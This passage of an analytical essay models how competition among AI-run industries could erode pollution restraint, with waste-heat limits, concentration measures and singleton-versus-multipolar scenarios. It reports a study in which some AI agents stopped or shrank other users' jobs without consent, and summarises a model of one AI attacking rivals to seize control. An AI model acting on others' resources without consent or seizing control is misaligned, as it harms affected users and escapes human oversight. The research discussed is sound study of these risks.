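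Selection could also run faster than the formula predicts. Patel suggests that an AI firm might select among its own departments, giving more capital and computing power to those that perform well. This could happen over weeks, without the firm having to outgrow its competitors. If the measure of performance leaves out pollution, clean departments would lose resources to dirty ones, even if the firm's owners never decided to give up restraint.

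Accidental changes could also go mostly one way. In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), Millidge worries that AI systems that keep learning from one another could drift away from human interests even if the drift is random, because almost all directions lead away. If 5% of restrained capital became unrestrained in each doubling and none changed back, the restrained share would halve about every 14 doublings even if c were zero.

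Millidge also points out that AI systems could share parts of what they have learned, such as their weights (the numbers that store a model's training), and compares this to bacteria passing genes to one another. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* makes the same comparison and notes that AI systems might search deliberately for useful variations, whereas biological evolution relies on random mutations.

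Sharing of this kind could either help or hurt restraint. When firms reproduce only by copying themselves whole, a careless group that invents a better robot spreads its careless policy along with the robot. If careful groups can copy the robot without the policy, their only remaining disadvantage is the one restraint itself causes. But a routine for skipping waste treatment could spread just as easily. Millidge expects sharing to produce rapid shifts and to make AI systems more alike. If all ten industrial groups ran on the same model and shared its habits, they would all be careful or all be careless, and selection would have little variation to act on.

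Who does the selecting also matters. *The Selfish Machine*, a reply to Dan Hendrycks's early case that natural selection would favour selfish AI agents, argues that selection by planners can favour docile and obedient systems, even in a ruthless market. It accepts that AI systems reproducing without human supervision could be very dangerous. Boudry repeats the point in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), comparing breeding with going feral. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find a similar distinction useful, between "breeder" settings that humans control and open "ecosystem" settings, but want regulators to have measurable thresholds for telling when a system has become able to evolve.

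Boudry thinks a recent paper by three biologists and AI researchers overstated how close AI is to the open kind of setting. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered by citing the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of certainty is no reason to put off cheap measures against serious harm.

Neither side's answer settles much about the environment, because an obedient AI system will still dump waste if its owner tells it to. Breeding AI systems protects clean air only if the breeders want clean air. Careless owners who choose the cheapest systems would select against restraint even if no AI escaped human control. But if governments or customers refused to buy from dirty factories, restrained groups would grow faster and c would be negative.

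### Changing sides

Restraint can also disappear through imitation rather than selection, when an actor looks at its rivals and changes its own policy to match theirs.

Blume and Easley deliberately left imitation out of their models because its importance depends on how fast people learn compared with how fast they trade. In a small, slow market such as housing in Ithaca, New York, people may learn from each other faster than they trade, so they expect learning to drive what happens. In a highly developed financial market, trading may be much faster than learning, so the movement of wealth drives what happens. By this reasoning, an AI economy would resemble the Ithaca housing market. Its factories might take a year to double while its managers exchanged information every hour, so most imitation could happen before selection had much effect.

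Hirshleifer, Lo and Zhang (2023) modelled how investment styles spread from one investor to another through imitation. Their model tracks which style investors adopt, while the models of Yan and of Scholl and colleagues track how much money each kind of investor has.

Imitation can erode restraint much faster than selection, as a rough calculation shows. In the earlier pair, with a one-year doubling time, a c of 5% and a spread of 30%, the careless actor outgrows the careful one in only about 55% of years. If every board compared itself each year with one rival chosen at random, and always copied the policy of whichever had grown faster, the odds of restraint would halve about every seven and a half years, compared with 20 years under selection. Luck slows this kind of imitation as well, since the careful actor grows faster in the other 45% of comparisons and the careless one then adopts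 its policy.

Boards that understand the accounts don't need to compare results. An AI board could calculate that restraint reduces growth by 3.5 points a year and drop it the same day. It could also drop restraint earlier because it expected its rivals to, which is Bostrom's point about actors who foresee defeat. But a board might keep restraint if its owners cared enough about clean air to accept slower growth. Selection removes such owners slowly, while imitation removes restraint quickly only among actors that care more about growth than about the environment.

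Environmental restraint is easier to restore when careful groups gave it up to copy their rivals than when those rivals displaced them. A careful group that gave up its scrubbers to keep pace still has its factories, and its owners may still prefer clean air, so a law that also bound its rivals could bring the scrubbers back. After selection, most of the factories belong to owners who never wanted scrubbers, and they would have to agree to the law.

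## How much unrestrained growth the environment can take

The erosion formula gives the restrained actors' share of the economy, but the atmosphere responds to total damage. Suppose the air in the example of the ten industrial groups can take a hundred times the careless groups' original smoke. Growth uses up that margin in fewer than seven doublings, when the careful groups still hold 39% of output. The air is then unfit to breathe, although selection would need dozens more doublings to remove the careful groups. To protect the environment, consolidation has to happen before the economy crosses the damage threshold, and that crossing may come much sooner than the erosion time.

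### Waste heat

Waste heat is a useful test case because nobody can filter it out. Almost all the energy that a smelter or data centre uses becomes heat, however clean the source, and Earth sheds extra heat only by getting warmer and radiating more into space. In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, Balbi and Lingam (2024) estimate that waste heat now averages about 0.04 watts per square metre of Earth's surface. Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, after reflecting 100 of the 340 that arrive (Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues, 2021, *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity*, in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's sixth assessment).

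Suppose serious damage begins when waste heat reaches 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs. That is 2.4 watts per square metre, or about 1,220 terawatts over the whole planet, some 60 times present world energy use. Forster and colleagues estimate that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds 3.93 watts per square metre and eventually warms the planet by 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4. If the climate responds to waste heat in the same way, 2.4 watts per square metre would eventually warm it by about 1.8°C, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.4. They separately estimate that Earth radiates 1.16 watts per square metre more for each degree of warming, which gives 2.1°C. Waste heat at the 1% level would therefore add roughly 2°C to any warming from greenhouse gases.

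Balbi and Lingam use a simpler formula. Heat radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, so if waste heat equals a fraction h of absorbed sunlight, and the surface now averages 288 kelvin (15°C), then

warming = 288 × ((1 + h)^(1/4) − 1)

For h = 1%, this gives only 0.7°C of warming. The formula ignores changes to the air, clouds and ice that would amplify the warming, and they think the figure is probably too low. The formula is still useful for larger amounts of heat, where the usual climate estimates become less reliable. The next table shows how much energy use would have to grow from 20 terawatts to cause each of three levels of warming they discuss.

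| Warming | Expected effect | Waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Doublings of present energy use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6°C | Possible worldwide collapse of biodiversity | 9% | 9 |
| 12°C | Large regions too hot for humans and most other mammals | 18% | 10 |
| 42°C | Oceans begin to lose their water | 72% | 12 |

With the stronger response that Forster and colleagues estimate, warming would reach 6°C and 12°C nearly one and a half doublings earlier than in the table. The extra 2°C at the 1% line would do serious damage but would not make Earth uninhabitable. The damage threshold in the strict sense lies roughly three or four doublings beyond that line. Those doublings would take 70 to 90 years at 3% growth, or three or four years in an economy that doubles annually.

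Balbi and Lingam's main result is that an Earth-like planet becomes uninhabitable within about 1,000 years if its energy use grows by about 1% a year, which amounts to 14 doublings. They count from the start of industrial growth, using 1800 as the reference date for Earth, and nearly five of those doublings have happened since then.

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, use similar physics to calculate that if energy demand grew by 15% a year, the recent pace for data centres, waste heat would bring Earth's surface to 100°C in 67 years, or about 14 doublings. Their calculation leaves out the natural greenhouse effect, so it starts from a planet at about −18°C. Starting from the real 15°C, the surface would reach 100°C about one doubling sooner. Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, puts the thermodynamic limit to growth less than 400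 years away, or about 26 years after someone invents an artificial superintelligence. These dates differ mainly because the assumed growth rates differ, but the number of doublings is much less uncertain.

Machines would have little reason of their own to stop growth. The maximum efficiency of a heat engine is one minus the ratio of its cold temperature to its hot one, both in kelvin. For an engine running at 600 kelvin, 12°C of warming lowers the maximum from 52% to 50%, so warming that drove humans out of much of the planet would barely affect a power station.

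### How few careless actors it takes

Suppose restrained actors release no heat on Earth. If unrestrained actors start with half of the present 20 terawatts, their heat output must grow from 10 to about 1,220 terawatts to reach the 1% line, which takes 6.9 doublings. With the Energy Institute's slightly lower figure for world energy supply, it takes 7.0. The table also gives the restrained share of the economy at that point for three values of the restraint cost c.

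| Unrestrained actors' starting share | Doublings until they reach the 1% line alone | Restrained share then, c = 1% | c = 10% | c = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.9 | 49% | 38% | 19% |
| 10% | 9.3 | 89% | 83% | 57% |
| 1% | 12.6 | 99% | 98% | 88% |

In the bottom row, nearly everyone agrees to spare the environment and almost nobody breaks the agreement, but the unrestrained 1% of the economy still does the damage by itself. Cutting the unrestrained actors' starting share to a tenth delays the damage by only 3.3 doublings, the number it takes to grow tenfold. Technology that cuts industry's heat output to a tenth would delay it by the same amount.

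Those extra doublings may not take long. According to *The industrial explosion*, robots might double in number one to five times before their growth rate doubles. Suppose that the first doubling takes a year, the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, and energy use rises with the number of robots. Unrestrained actors would then reach the 1% line in 3.9 years if they started with half the economy and in 4.6 years if they started with 1%, a delay of less than nine months. According to the same paper, world energy use could rise by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. Even the lower figure would take the planet to the 12°C row if the heat came from fuel or fusion and stayed on Earth.

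If restraint slows growth only slightly, the environmental damage arrives before competition has much reduced the restrained actors' share of the economy. For that share to fall from half to 1% within 6.9 doublings, restraint would have to take away about 96% of their growth. Output may grow faster than energy use, as it has over the past 75 years, and could double perhaps ten times while energy use doubles seven times. Even then, the restrained actors would still hold a third of the economy if restraint took away 10% of their growth (c = 10%).

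For heat, however, c might be close to 96%. An actor that runs its factories on fusion and refuses to release more heat cannot increase its energy use, so it can grow only by becoming more efficient. In that case, the careful camp shrinks to under 1% of the economy at about the time the careless camp reaches the line. The low restraint costs in the table assume that careful actors can put their heat somewhere else, such as space, or can keep growing without releasing more of it.

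### Copying the ruthless until later

Under the strategy-stealing assumption, a term from the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, careful actors avoid any disadvantage by copying the ruthless ones until the contest is over. This makes c zero in the erosion formula, so careful actors who start with half the economy still have half at the end.

The plan works well for spending that can wait, like that of Shulman's patient colonists. An actor that wants to found universities may even end up founding more of them if it builds factories first, since a larger economy can pay for more.

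Environmental damage comes sooner if restrained actors copy unrestrained ones. If the restrained half of an economy abandons restraint to keep its share, the whole economy reaches the 1% line after 5.9 doublings, one doubling earlier than the unrestrained half would have reached it alone. The effect is much larger when most actors are restrained. Suppose 99% of the economy is restrained and grows 10% more slowly as a result. By staying restrained, these actors lose less than one and a half percentage points of their share over the 12.6 doublings it takes the other 1% to reach the line. If they abandon restraint to avoid that loss, the economy reaches the line after 5.9 doublings, less than half the time.

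If the careful actors waited until they had won to repair the climate, some of the damage would remain. Their waste heat would stop when they switched off the machines, but the oceans would retain the heat they had absorbed. Forster and colleagues report that about 91% of the extra energy Earth has taken up in recent decades went into the oceans, and they expect ice sheets to keep adjusting for millennia. Species and populations that died in the meantime would not come back. The oceans also warm slowly, which hides the problem at first because the full 2°C takes centuries to appear. In an economy that doubles every year, waste heat would equal about a third of all absorbed sunlight five years after crossing the 1% line, enough for about 20°C of eventual warming even by the simple formula.

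Carlsmith discusses the assumption at length and lists several other ways it can fail. Some good actors refuse to lie or steal. Some values may spread more easily by persuasion than others, and actors who accept drift in their successors' values don't have to spend resources preventing it. Less reflective actors may move faster, even when this leads to mistakes by their own standards. Two others on his list apply directly to the environment. The winning strategy may itself cause harm that good actors want to avoid, such as pollution, and good actors may have to protect frail biological humans, a vulnerability their rivals don't share.

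Protecting against that vulnerability need not be very expensive. After six doublings the economy would be 64 times its present size, and 1% of its output would equal nearly two thirds of the world's entire output today. A strategy-stealing actor could spend that on sealed, cooled cities and keep competing at almost full speed. This seems to me the best version of the plan, but it would save people while giving up most of the rest of nature. The builders would also have to start well before the heat arrived, and everyone inside would depend on whoever ran the cooling for their air, including during any wars or bankruptcies that the competition later caused.

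### Other thresholds, and industry in space

Waste heat leaves room for a lot of growth, but other kinds of damage could limit it sooner. By 2019 human activity was trapping a net extra 2.72 watts per square metre, mostly through greenhouse gases, according to Forster and colleagues. That is more than the 2.4 watts in the example and almost 70 times the waste heat of the present economy. An industry that keeps burning fossil fuels can therefore do this much damage without doubling again. Toxic pollution might also pass a limit early, but unlike heat, some of it can be filtered out.

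Careful actors could offset the warming for a time by reflecting sunlight. Balbi and Lingam mention particles in the upper atmosphere and shades in space. One group could pay for these without its rivals' consent, which makes them attractive when agreement is hard to reach. Reflecting a tenth of the sunlight that Earth now absorbs would move the 1% line to about 11% and allow about 3.5 more doublings of industry. After that, each doubling would need about twice as much shade, and crops and solar panels would also lose light.

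Moving industry into orbit would help for longer. Nachtrieb and Smith describe plans for data centres in space, where solar power is nearly constant and equipment can radiate its heat away, and report that SpaceX has applied for permission to launch a constellation of them. But moving nine tenths of all industry off the planet would allow only the usual 3.3 doublings if the remaining tenth kept growing on the ground. To stay below the line for good, the actors would have to put nearly all further growth in space. They also couldn't beam much of the energy back down, because it would turn into heat on Earth.

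Solar power on the ground reduces the heat problem less than one might expect. Panels add heat only because they absorb light that the ground or clouds would have reflected. A perfectly black and efficient panel adds 0.3 watts of heat for each watt it supplies, by Balbi and Lingam's formula. A panel that turns a fifth of the light into electricity would add about 1.5 watts if it covered ground as reflective as the planet's average, and less over darker ground. A nuclear plant that turns 40% of its heat into electricity adds 2.5 watts. At 1.5 watts for solar, switching from nuclear would let energy use grow by less than one doubling for the same added heat.

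Solar panels also need land. Sunlight reaching Earth's surface averages about 185 watts per square metre, so 20% efficient panels would have to cover about a fifth of all land to supply the 1,220 terawatts in the example. In Nachtrieb and Smith's simulation, which assumes that AI's energy demand grows 15% a year, panels cover all land by about 2100. Two doublings earlier, they would cover only a quarter of it, and farmers might still see the problem as local.

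## What counts as few actors, and whether few actors restrain themselves

Early consolidation protects the environment only if it leaves few enough actors before industry reaches the damage threshold and those actors then restrain themselves. The number of actors depends on whether we count sellers, owners or decision-makers, because a thousand sellers can all obey one decision-maker and a single seller can have a million owners.

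### Sales, ownership, computing power and control

Competition authorities usually start with sales. Their standard measure, the Herfindahl index, is the sum of the squares of all firms' market shares. An example in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* has four firms with 30, 30, 20 and 20% of a market, so the index is

30² + 30² + 20² + 20² = 2,600

A single firm with the whole market scores 10,000. US authorities generally call a market moderately concentrated if it scores between 1,000 and 1,800, and highly concentrated if it scores above that. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equally sized firms that would produce the same score, which is 3.8 in this case.

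The ten equal industrial groups score 1,000 on the index. Suppose restraint slows the careful five's growth by a tenth. By the time the careless five have doubled ten times, the careful groups' share has fallen from half to a third, but the index has risen only to 1,111. If selection continued until only the careless five remained, at equal size, the index would be 2,000, which the authorities would call highly concentrated. A rising index can therefore result from the loss of restraint that consolidation is supposed to prevent.

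The same formula works for shares of ownership or computing power, but it can give very different answers, as four imaginary economies show.

| Economy | Sales | Ownership | Computing power | Who decides about pollution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fund holds most of the shares in all ten groups | Ten equal sellers | One main owner | Ten holders | The fund |
| One company owns every data centre and rents them to ten independent groups | Ten equal sellers | Ten owners | One holder | Ten groups, unless the landlord sets conditions |
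| One giant with a million small shareholders obeys a strict emissions law | One seller | A million owners | One holder | The government |
| Ten independent groups obey a worldwide limit that an AI system enforces | Ten equal sellers | Ten owners | Ten holders | Whoever sets the limit |

An actor decides for itself, so only the last column gives the number of actors. The last row follows Bostrom's point that a singleton need not be monolithic. It could contain many agents with their own goals, and a superintelligent machine that enforced only a few background rules might be almost undetectable in daily life. Control is the hardest of the four to measure, because a landlord that has never interfered may still be able to switch off its tenants, and an owner may be unable to control its divisions.

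Millidge sorts possible futures by how many AIs hold control. In a singleton world, one AI decides everything. In an "AI-oligopoly", a few AIs compete in a fairly stable balance. In a "fully diluted" world, almost unlimited numbers of AIs interact, either in an organised market or in a struggle for subsistence. Millidge treats this as a sliding scale, with different theories useful at different points. Game theory suits a few AIs that must each work out how the others will respond, while economists and biologists have other tools for very large populations. An oligopolist can see that its own pollution affects the environment, but an AI in a fully diluted world can correctly conclude that its own makes no difference.

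### Bearing a share of the damage

Suppose a unit of pollution saves the actor that emits it 1 and does 5 of damage, shared equally among N actors. The polluter bears 5/N of the damage, so it gains from polluting only if N is more than five. With four actors, each would lose 1.25 to save 1, so all four restrain themselves without any agreement. With ten, each would lose 0.5 to save 1, so all ten pollute. If each emits one unit, the total damage is 50, and each actor bears 5 of it to save 1, which leaves it 4 worse off than if nobody had polluted.

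When actors differ in size, only those with more than a fifth of the economy hold back. If one group has 55% of the economy and nine have 5% each, the concentration index is 3,250, higher than the 2,500 for four equal groups. But the nine small groups still pollute, and they run 45% of industry. On their own they would reach the 1% line for waste heat only about 1.2 doublings later than the whole economy would.

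Restraint is rarely all or nothing, though. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, assumed that the cost of cutting emissions rises with the square of the cut, so the first cuts are cheap and the last ones expensive. A country acting alone keeps cutting until the next cut costs as much as the damage it prevents within that country's own borders. If countries differ only in size, this gives

a country's cut = its share of world output × the cut that would be best for the world

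If each country acts alone, the average cut, weighted by output, equals the Herfindahl index (on a scale from 0 to 1) times the cut that would be best for them all. Ten equal countries would make 10% of the best cut. The figure was about 12% for the actual sizes of national economies, and 11% in a more detailed model with 12 regions. The average rises smoothly with concentration, with no jump at five actors, but even two equal actors would make only half of the best cut.

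Fewer actors also find it easier to agree. In *Climate Clubs to Overcome Free-Riding*, in Issues in Science and Technology, Nordhaus cited the philosopher David Hume's view that two neighbours could agree to drain a meadow they shared but a thousand could not. In Nordhaus's model, stable agreements have only two or three members, however many countries there are. Each new member raises the cut that the group demands of everyone, while a country that leaves still benefits from the cuts of those that stay. If identical countries form pairs, they restrain themselves as follows.

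| Number of equal actors | Restraint when each acts alone (% of best level) | Restraint in stable pairs (% of best level) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 20% |
| 4 | 25% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 100% |

So going from ten actors to two could raise restraint from a fifth of the best level to all of it. Payments can have a similar effect without consolidation. Dutta and Mateen (2025) also found that a climate club has at most three members without payments. The club can grow to half of all countries if members pay non-members directly, and to all countries if everyone can contribute to the payments.

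### Actors with little to lose

The 1/N argument assumes that the actors who decide whether to pollute also bear the damage. Suppose that people bear 4.8 of the 5 units of damage in the example and machines bear 0.2, perhaps because cooling becomes slightly less efficient. A single AI system that owned everything and cared only about its machines would pollute, because it would lose 0.2 to save 1. Four groups that answered to people would still hold back. Consolidation would therefore not give AI actors a reason to spare a living biosphere if they were indifferent to it.

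Even an owner who profits from nature may destroy it. Cropper (1988), in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, studied a fishery with a sole owner. If the fish multiply more slowly than the owner's discount rate (the yearly rate at which the owner marks down future income) and the stock is small enough, the most profitable plan is to catch them all. A large stock may be safe even at a high discount rate. But if the stock is close to the size below which it would shrink even without fishing, an owner with a low discount rate may also profit most by catching all the fish.

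This could matter a lot in a fast economy, because discount rates tend to follow what an investment would earn elsewhere. A forest worth 100 that grows by 5% a year would be worth 163 after ten years. If the owner sold it and invested the 100 in an economy that doubled every year, the money would grow to 102,400. Cropper's proof assumes that the owner can survive without the resource, which fits machines better than people, who need air to breathe.

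In *Harvesting the Commons*, Dasgupta, Mitra and Sorger (2016) describe how a shared resource's survival depends on how many users it has and how patient they are. If users don't cooperate, the more of them there are, the faster the resource must regrow to survive. But if it regrows more slowly than they discount the future, even a group that acts as one does best by using it up. Having few actors therefore saves only resources that regrow faster than their owners discount the future but too slowly to survive many competing users. As the economy speeds up and discount rates rise, even a few owners may use up forests and fisheries they would otherwise have kept.

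Dasgupta and colleagues also show that a commons can survive without rules if harvesting is expensive enough. In their worked example, halving the cost of harvesting more than halves the number of users the resource can support. They note that the analysis also covers pollution. Robots that make logging or mining cheap could therefore make agreement necessary where it wasn't before.

### Two rivals

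Having only one competitor can also make losing to it more frightening. In the example, if one of two actors pollutes and the other does not, the polluter loses 1.5 and its rival loses 2.5, which gives the polluter a lead of 1. An actor will therefore pollute if it values each point of lead at more than 1.5 points of its own wealth. Among four actors, a polluter loses only 0.25 and gains the same lead over each of the others, so a rivalry one sixth as strong is enough to make it pollute. Two actors would therefore be safer than four if rivalry were equally intense in both cases.

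But it probably would not be. Two armed powers may each see the other as their only threat, while ten traders mostly care about their own profits. If the two powers care only about who leads, they have no reason to sign a treaty, because they are level whether both pollute or both stop. The ten traders pollute if left alone, but each would be 4 better off under a treaty that all of them kept. So two powers in an arms race may restrain themselves less than ten traders, but only if the traders can enforce their treaty.

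In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, Snidal argued that concern about who gains more impedes cooperation between two states but matters less as the number of states grows. If two of ten states sign a trade deal, for example, both may gain on the other eight. In an exchange between Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), Joseph Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the opposing argument, and Snidal replied with a further proof that did not depend on them. The trade example does not carry over well to clean air, because if two of ten states pay for it, the other eight breathe it for free and gain on the two that paid.

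An oligopoly may also split into two rival blocs. Millidge thinks strategy games with several human players are a reasonable model of competing AIs. In those games the weaker players gang up on whoever is winning, and the alliances usually settle into two almost equal blocs that stay at war. Ten AIs arranged like that might pollute as two rivals would.

### Agents that share a budget

Experiments with current AI agents have tested whether one decision-maker manages a shared resource better than several. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared a single agent that served all users with teams in which each user had a separate agent. They used up to five models and 77 scenarios, and usually ran each scenario 20 times. There were four simulated settings:

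- Between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight budget of AI computing that was too small for all their jobs.
- Four programmers wanted fixes merged into a shared codebase before a release deadline, and there was not time for all of them.
- Urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic, so somebody else's routine visit had to move.
- Groups of 4 to 16 people had their assistants put together a joint food order or booking.

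The single agent did better in every setting. The table gives results for two Claude models, and the agents in each team could message each other. The first two rows are percentages of the best achievable value, and the clinic row is the percentage of cases in which the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

| Setting | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, team |
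|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Release deadline | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth setting, a single agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as a team. When agents could not communicate at all, the value they got from the computing budget fell to 7% for Opus 5 and 2% for Sonnet 5.

Larger teams did worse with the budget, partly because many agents did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents were more aggressive, stopping or shrinking other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did this. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so interfering sometimes helped the group while harming the users whose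 jobs were affected.

However, adding a team lead with no jobs of its own improved the budget results at every team size, and a lead told to rank jobs by value beat the single agent when there were four or eight users. At the clinic, clearer instructions raised the Opus 5 team from 71% to 95%, well above the single agent's 84%. Many agents could therefore do as well as one if they had a common rule or someone to direct them. But giving only the lead the tools to change jobs already consolidates control.

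These results are weaker evidence about owners than about coordination. The single agent was instructed to serve every user, so it resembles a public manager more than a monopolist. An owner with its own interests might have spent the whole budget on itself. The shortages also lasted a night or a morning, and the agents had no growth to compete for and no environment that could collapse. Using up the budget was not a mistake. The agents failed mostly because they stalled, set poor priorities or acted before reading a message. Real industrial groups could have all of these problems and also want different things.

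Poor coordination can even leave a resource underused. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents had eight jobs to complete. With one model, they completed 6 on average. When each agent's prompt contained a different number, the average rose to 7.25, but when all nine saw the same number, it fell to about 5.1. Agents chose each option about as often whether the numbers were shared or different, so the difference came from how their choices were spread across groups. Identical AI actors with identical information may all make the same choice when they need to divide the work.

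### One actor or several

In a draft called *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively argue that several superintelligent AIs would probably be safer for humanity than one. They imagine that each new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned, meaning its values match humanity's. If one AI defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of a good outcome. If a large population of AIs survives, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side, and people might also gain influence by joining coalitions, as small states do. They acknowledge that long wars between AIs could kill human bystanders, and that if such wars are likely enough, a single dominant AI might be safer.

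Restraint by a tenth of the economy would not protect the air much, though. If a tenth of industry stops releasing heat and the other nine tenths keep growing, waste heat reaches the 1% line after 6.1 doublings, compared with 5.9 if nobody shows restraint. The best number of actors therefore depends on how many of them have to care about the environment to save it. The next table compares one actor with five, where each actor has the same independent chance of caring.

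| What it takes to protect the environment | Each actor has a 10% chance of caring | Each actor has a 90% chance of caring |
|---|---|---|
| One actor, which must care | 10% | 90% |
| Five actors, at least one must care | 41% | Over 99.9% |
| Five actors, a majority must care | 0.9% | 99% |
| Five actors, all must care | 0.001% | 59% |

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's example fits the second row, in which a few allies are enough. That may be right for keeping some people alive, since a single friendly group could build sealed, cooled cities. Pollution without enforcement is closer to the last row, because one careless group can eventually do the damage alone. If a caring majority can force the others to stop, five actors are better than one when most AIs care, and much worse when most don't. The numbers also depend on the five chances being independent. If all five actors had the same flaws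 from the same training process, having several would add very little safety.

Millidge gives another reason to prefer several AIs to one. The maker of a singleton must get its values right the first time, but with many AIs, people can learn from the first one's faults and build a better second one. This helps with mistakes that show up early and can be reversed, but less with pollution that warms the oceans for centuries, because each new generation of AIs would still face the warming.

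The case for a singleton is strongest where many actors cannot restrain themselves. Bostrom wrote that a singleton could control selection and also prevent arms races and a destructive race into space. But it might lose more to bureaucracy than it saves, and trying to create one by force could start a war. A singleton would also have no better-run neighbours to adopt inventions from, though Bostrom suggested that a good one might make up for this by preserving varied societies within itself.

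Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also modelled which outcome is more likely. The first capable AI needs some time to prepare an attack, and the second lags behind it and then needs time to prepare a defence. One AI ends up in control if

attack time < lag + defence time

Suppose the second AI is 60 days behind and needs 3 days to defend itself. It loses if the first can complete an attack within 6 days. If it is only 15 days behind and the attack takes 30, it survives. The time an AI needs to become capable cancels out if it is the same for both, as the growth rate did in the erosion formula. They provisionally think attacks may well be quicker than defences and shorter than the lag, which would make a single AI the more likely outcome, so they recommend measures that would make several more likely. They add that readers who think one AI is safer can reverse the advice. With times this short,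 the contest would end within a fifth of a doubling even if the economy doubled every year, long before selection had weakened restraint much. But the winner would be the fastest attacker, which might not care about the air.

Bostrom's almost unnoticeable enforcer is a compromise because it could set one limit on pollution and leave most other decisions to many actors. It would still have to be strong enough to stop the largest industrial group, and an agency that strong could also raise the limit.

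## One country or company outgrowing the rest

An actor can also dominate the world economy without attacking anyone, by outgrowing the others until their share of world output is negligible. Actors that grow at the same steady rate keep the same relative sizes. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), argued that AI could change this, and that the leading country might end up producing more than 99% of world output. Davidson called the argument speculative and left out the possibility that other countries would intervene militarily.

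### A lead that widens by itself

If AI and robots did all the work, a country could spend its output on more labour, and growth might become superexponential. Davidson used a simple equation for this:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

Suppose a country's growth rate is kY, where Y is its output and k is a constant. A country twice as large then grows twice as fast, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. In this model, output becomes infinite after 1/(kY0) years, where Y0 is starting output, which is 33 years for a country that starts at 3% a year. A real economy would hit physical limits first, so the model can only describe growth before that point. Davidson notes that most economists don't expect growth to speed up much even after AGI (artificial general intelligence, here meaning AI and robots that can do all human work).

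Suppose two countries start with 60% and 40% of world output and the same k, and they neither trade nor copy each other. The equation implies that 1/Y falls by k every year in both countries, so the difference between their two values of 1/Y never changes. If L is the leader's output and S the smaller country's, then

1/S − 1/L = 1/40 − 1/60 = 1/120

When the leader holds 99%, L is 99 times S, so the left side equals 98/L and L equals 98 × 120 = 11,760. The leader's output has then grown to 196 times its starting level, or about 7.6 doublings, while the smaller country's has only tripled. Even a lead of 51 to 49 would become 99 to 1, after 11.2 doublings of the leader's output.

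Davidson explains the widening gap by measuring the lead in years. A country whose economy is 50% larger than another's is about 14 years ahead of it at 3% growth. If both follow the same accelerating path, the leader stays 14 years ahead. But once both economies double every two years, a 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, so the leader's economy is 128 times as large.

### The price of restraint when growth accelerates

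Under steady growth, faster growth does not change the number of doublings that selection needs. That result fails here, because the larger actor now gets a higher growth rate than the smaller one. Suppose a restrained and an unrestrained actor start at equal size and don't trade. The unrestrained one grows at the rate kU, where U is its output, and the restrained one at (1 − c)kR, where R is its output and c the restraint cost. The same algebra gives

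U/R = 1 − c + cG

where G is the number of times the unrestrained actor has multiplied its own size. With c at 10%, the ratio reaches 99 when G is 981, after 9.9 doublings of the unrestrained actor. With c at 1%, G must be 9,801, which takes 13.3 doublings. Steady growth would need 66 and 663.

When growth speeds up with size, a small handicap makes the restrained actor slightly smaller, which slows its growth further, and this feedback soon does more damage than the handicap itself. The restrained actor can grow to at most 1/c times its starting size before the unrestrained actor's output becomes infinite in the model. That limit is ten times if the handicap c is 10% and a hundred times if it is 1%. Cutting the handicap tenfold therefore gives the restrained actor only 3.3 more doublings, whereas under steady growth it would give hundreds.

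However, the same feedback can work in favour of a restrained actor that starts out ahead. The two grow at equal rates when (1 − c)R equals U, so the restrained actor pulls away if

R0/U0 > 1/(1 − c)

If c is 10%, a restrained actor needs to start at least 1.11 times as large as its rival to outgrow it, which means having 52.6% of their joint output. If c is 30%, it needs about 59%. With c at 10%, a restrained actor that starts with 60% of joint output reaches 99% after 8.0 of its own doublings, compared with 7.6 if it had no restraint.

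These figures assume that the growth rate doubles each time output doubles. If output must double m times for the growth rate to double, the lead that a restrained actor needs rises to 1/(1 − c)^m. *The industrial explosion* allows for values of m from one to five.

| Doublings of output before the growth rate doubles | Leader goes from 60% to 99% | Restrained actor falls from half to 1%, c = 10% | The same, c = 1% | Lead a restrained actor needs, c = 10% |
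|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.6 doublings | 9.9 | 13.3 | 1.11 times |
| 3 | 13.9 | 15.7 | 25.5 | 1.37 times |
| 5 | 20.8 | 20.0 | 36.2 | 1.69 times |
| Growth never speeds up | Never | 66 | 663 | No lead is enough |

Earth has room for about 13 doublings of energy use. The top row mostly fits within that limit and the second row mostly doesn't, so whether anyone can outgrow the rest on Earth depends heavily on how strongly growth accelerates.

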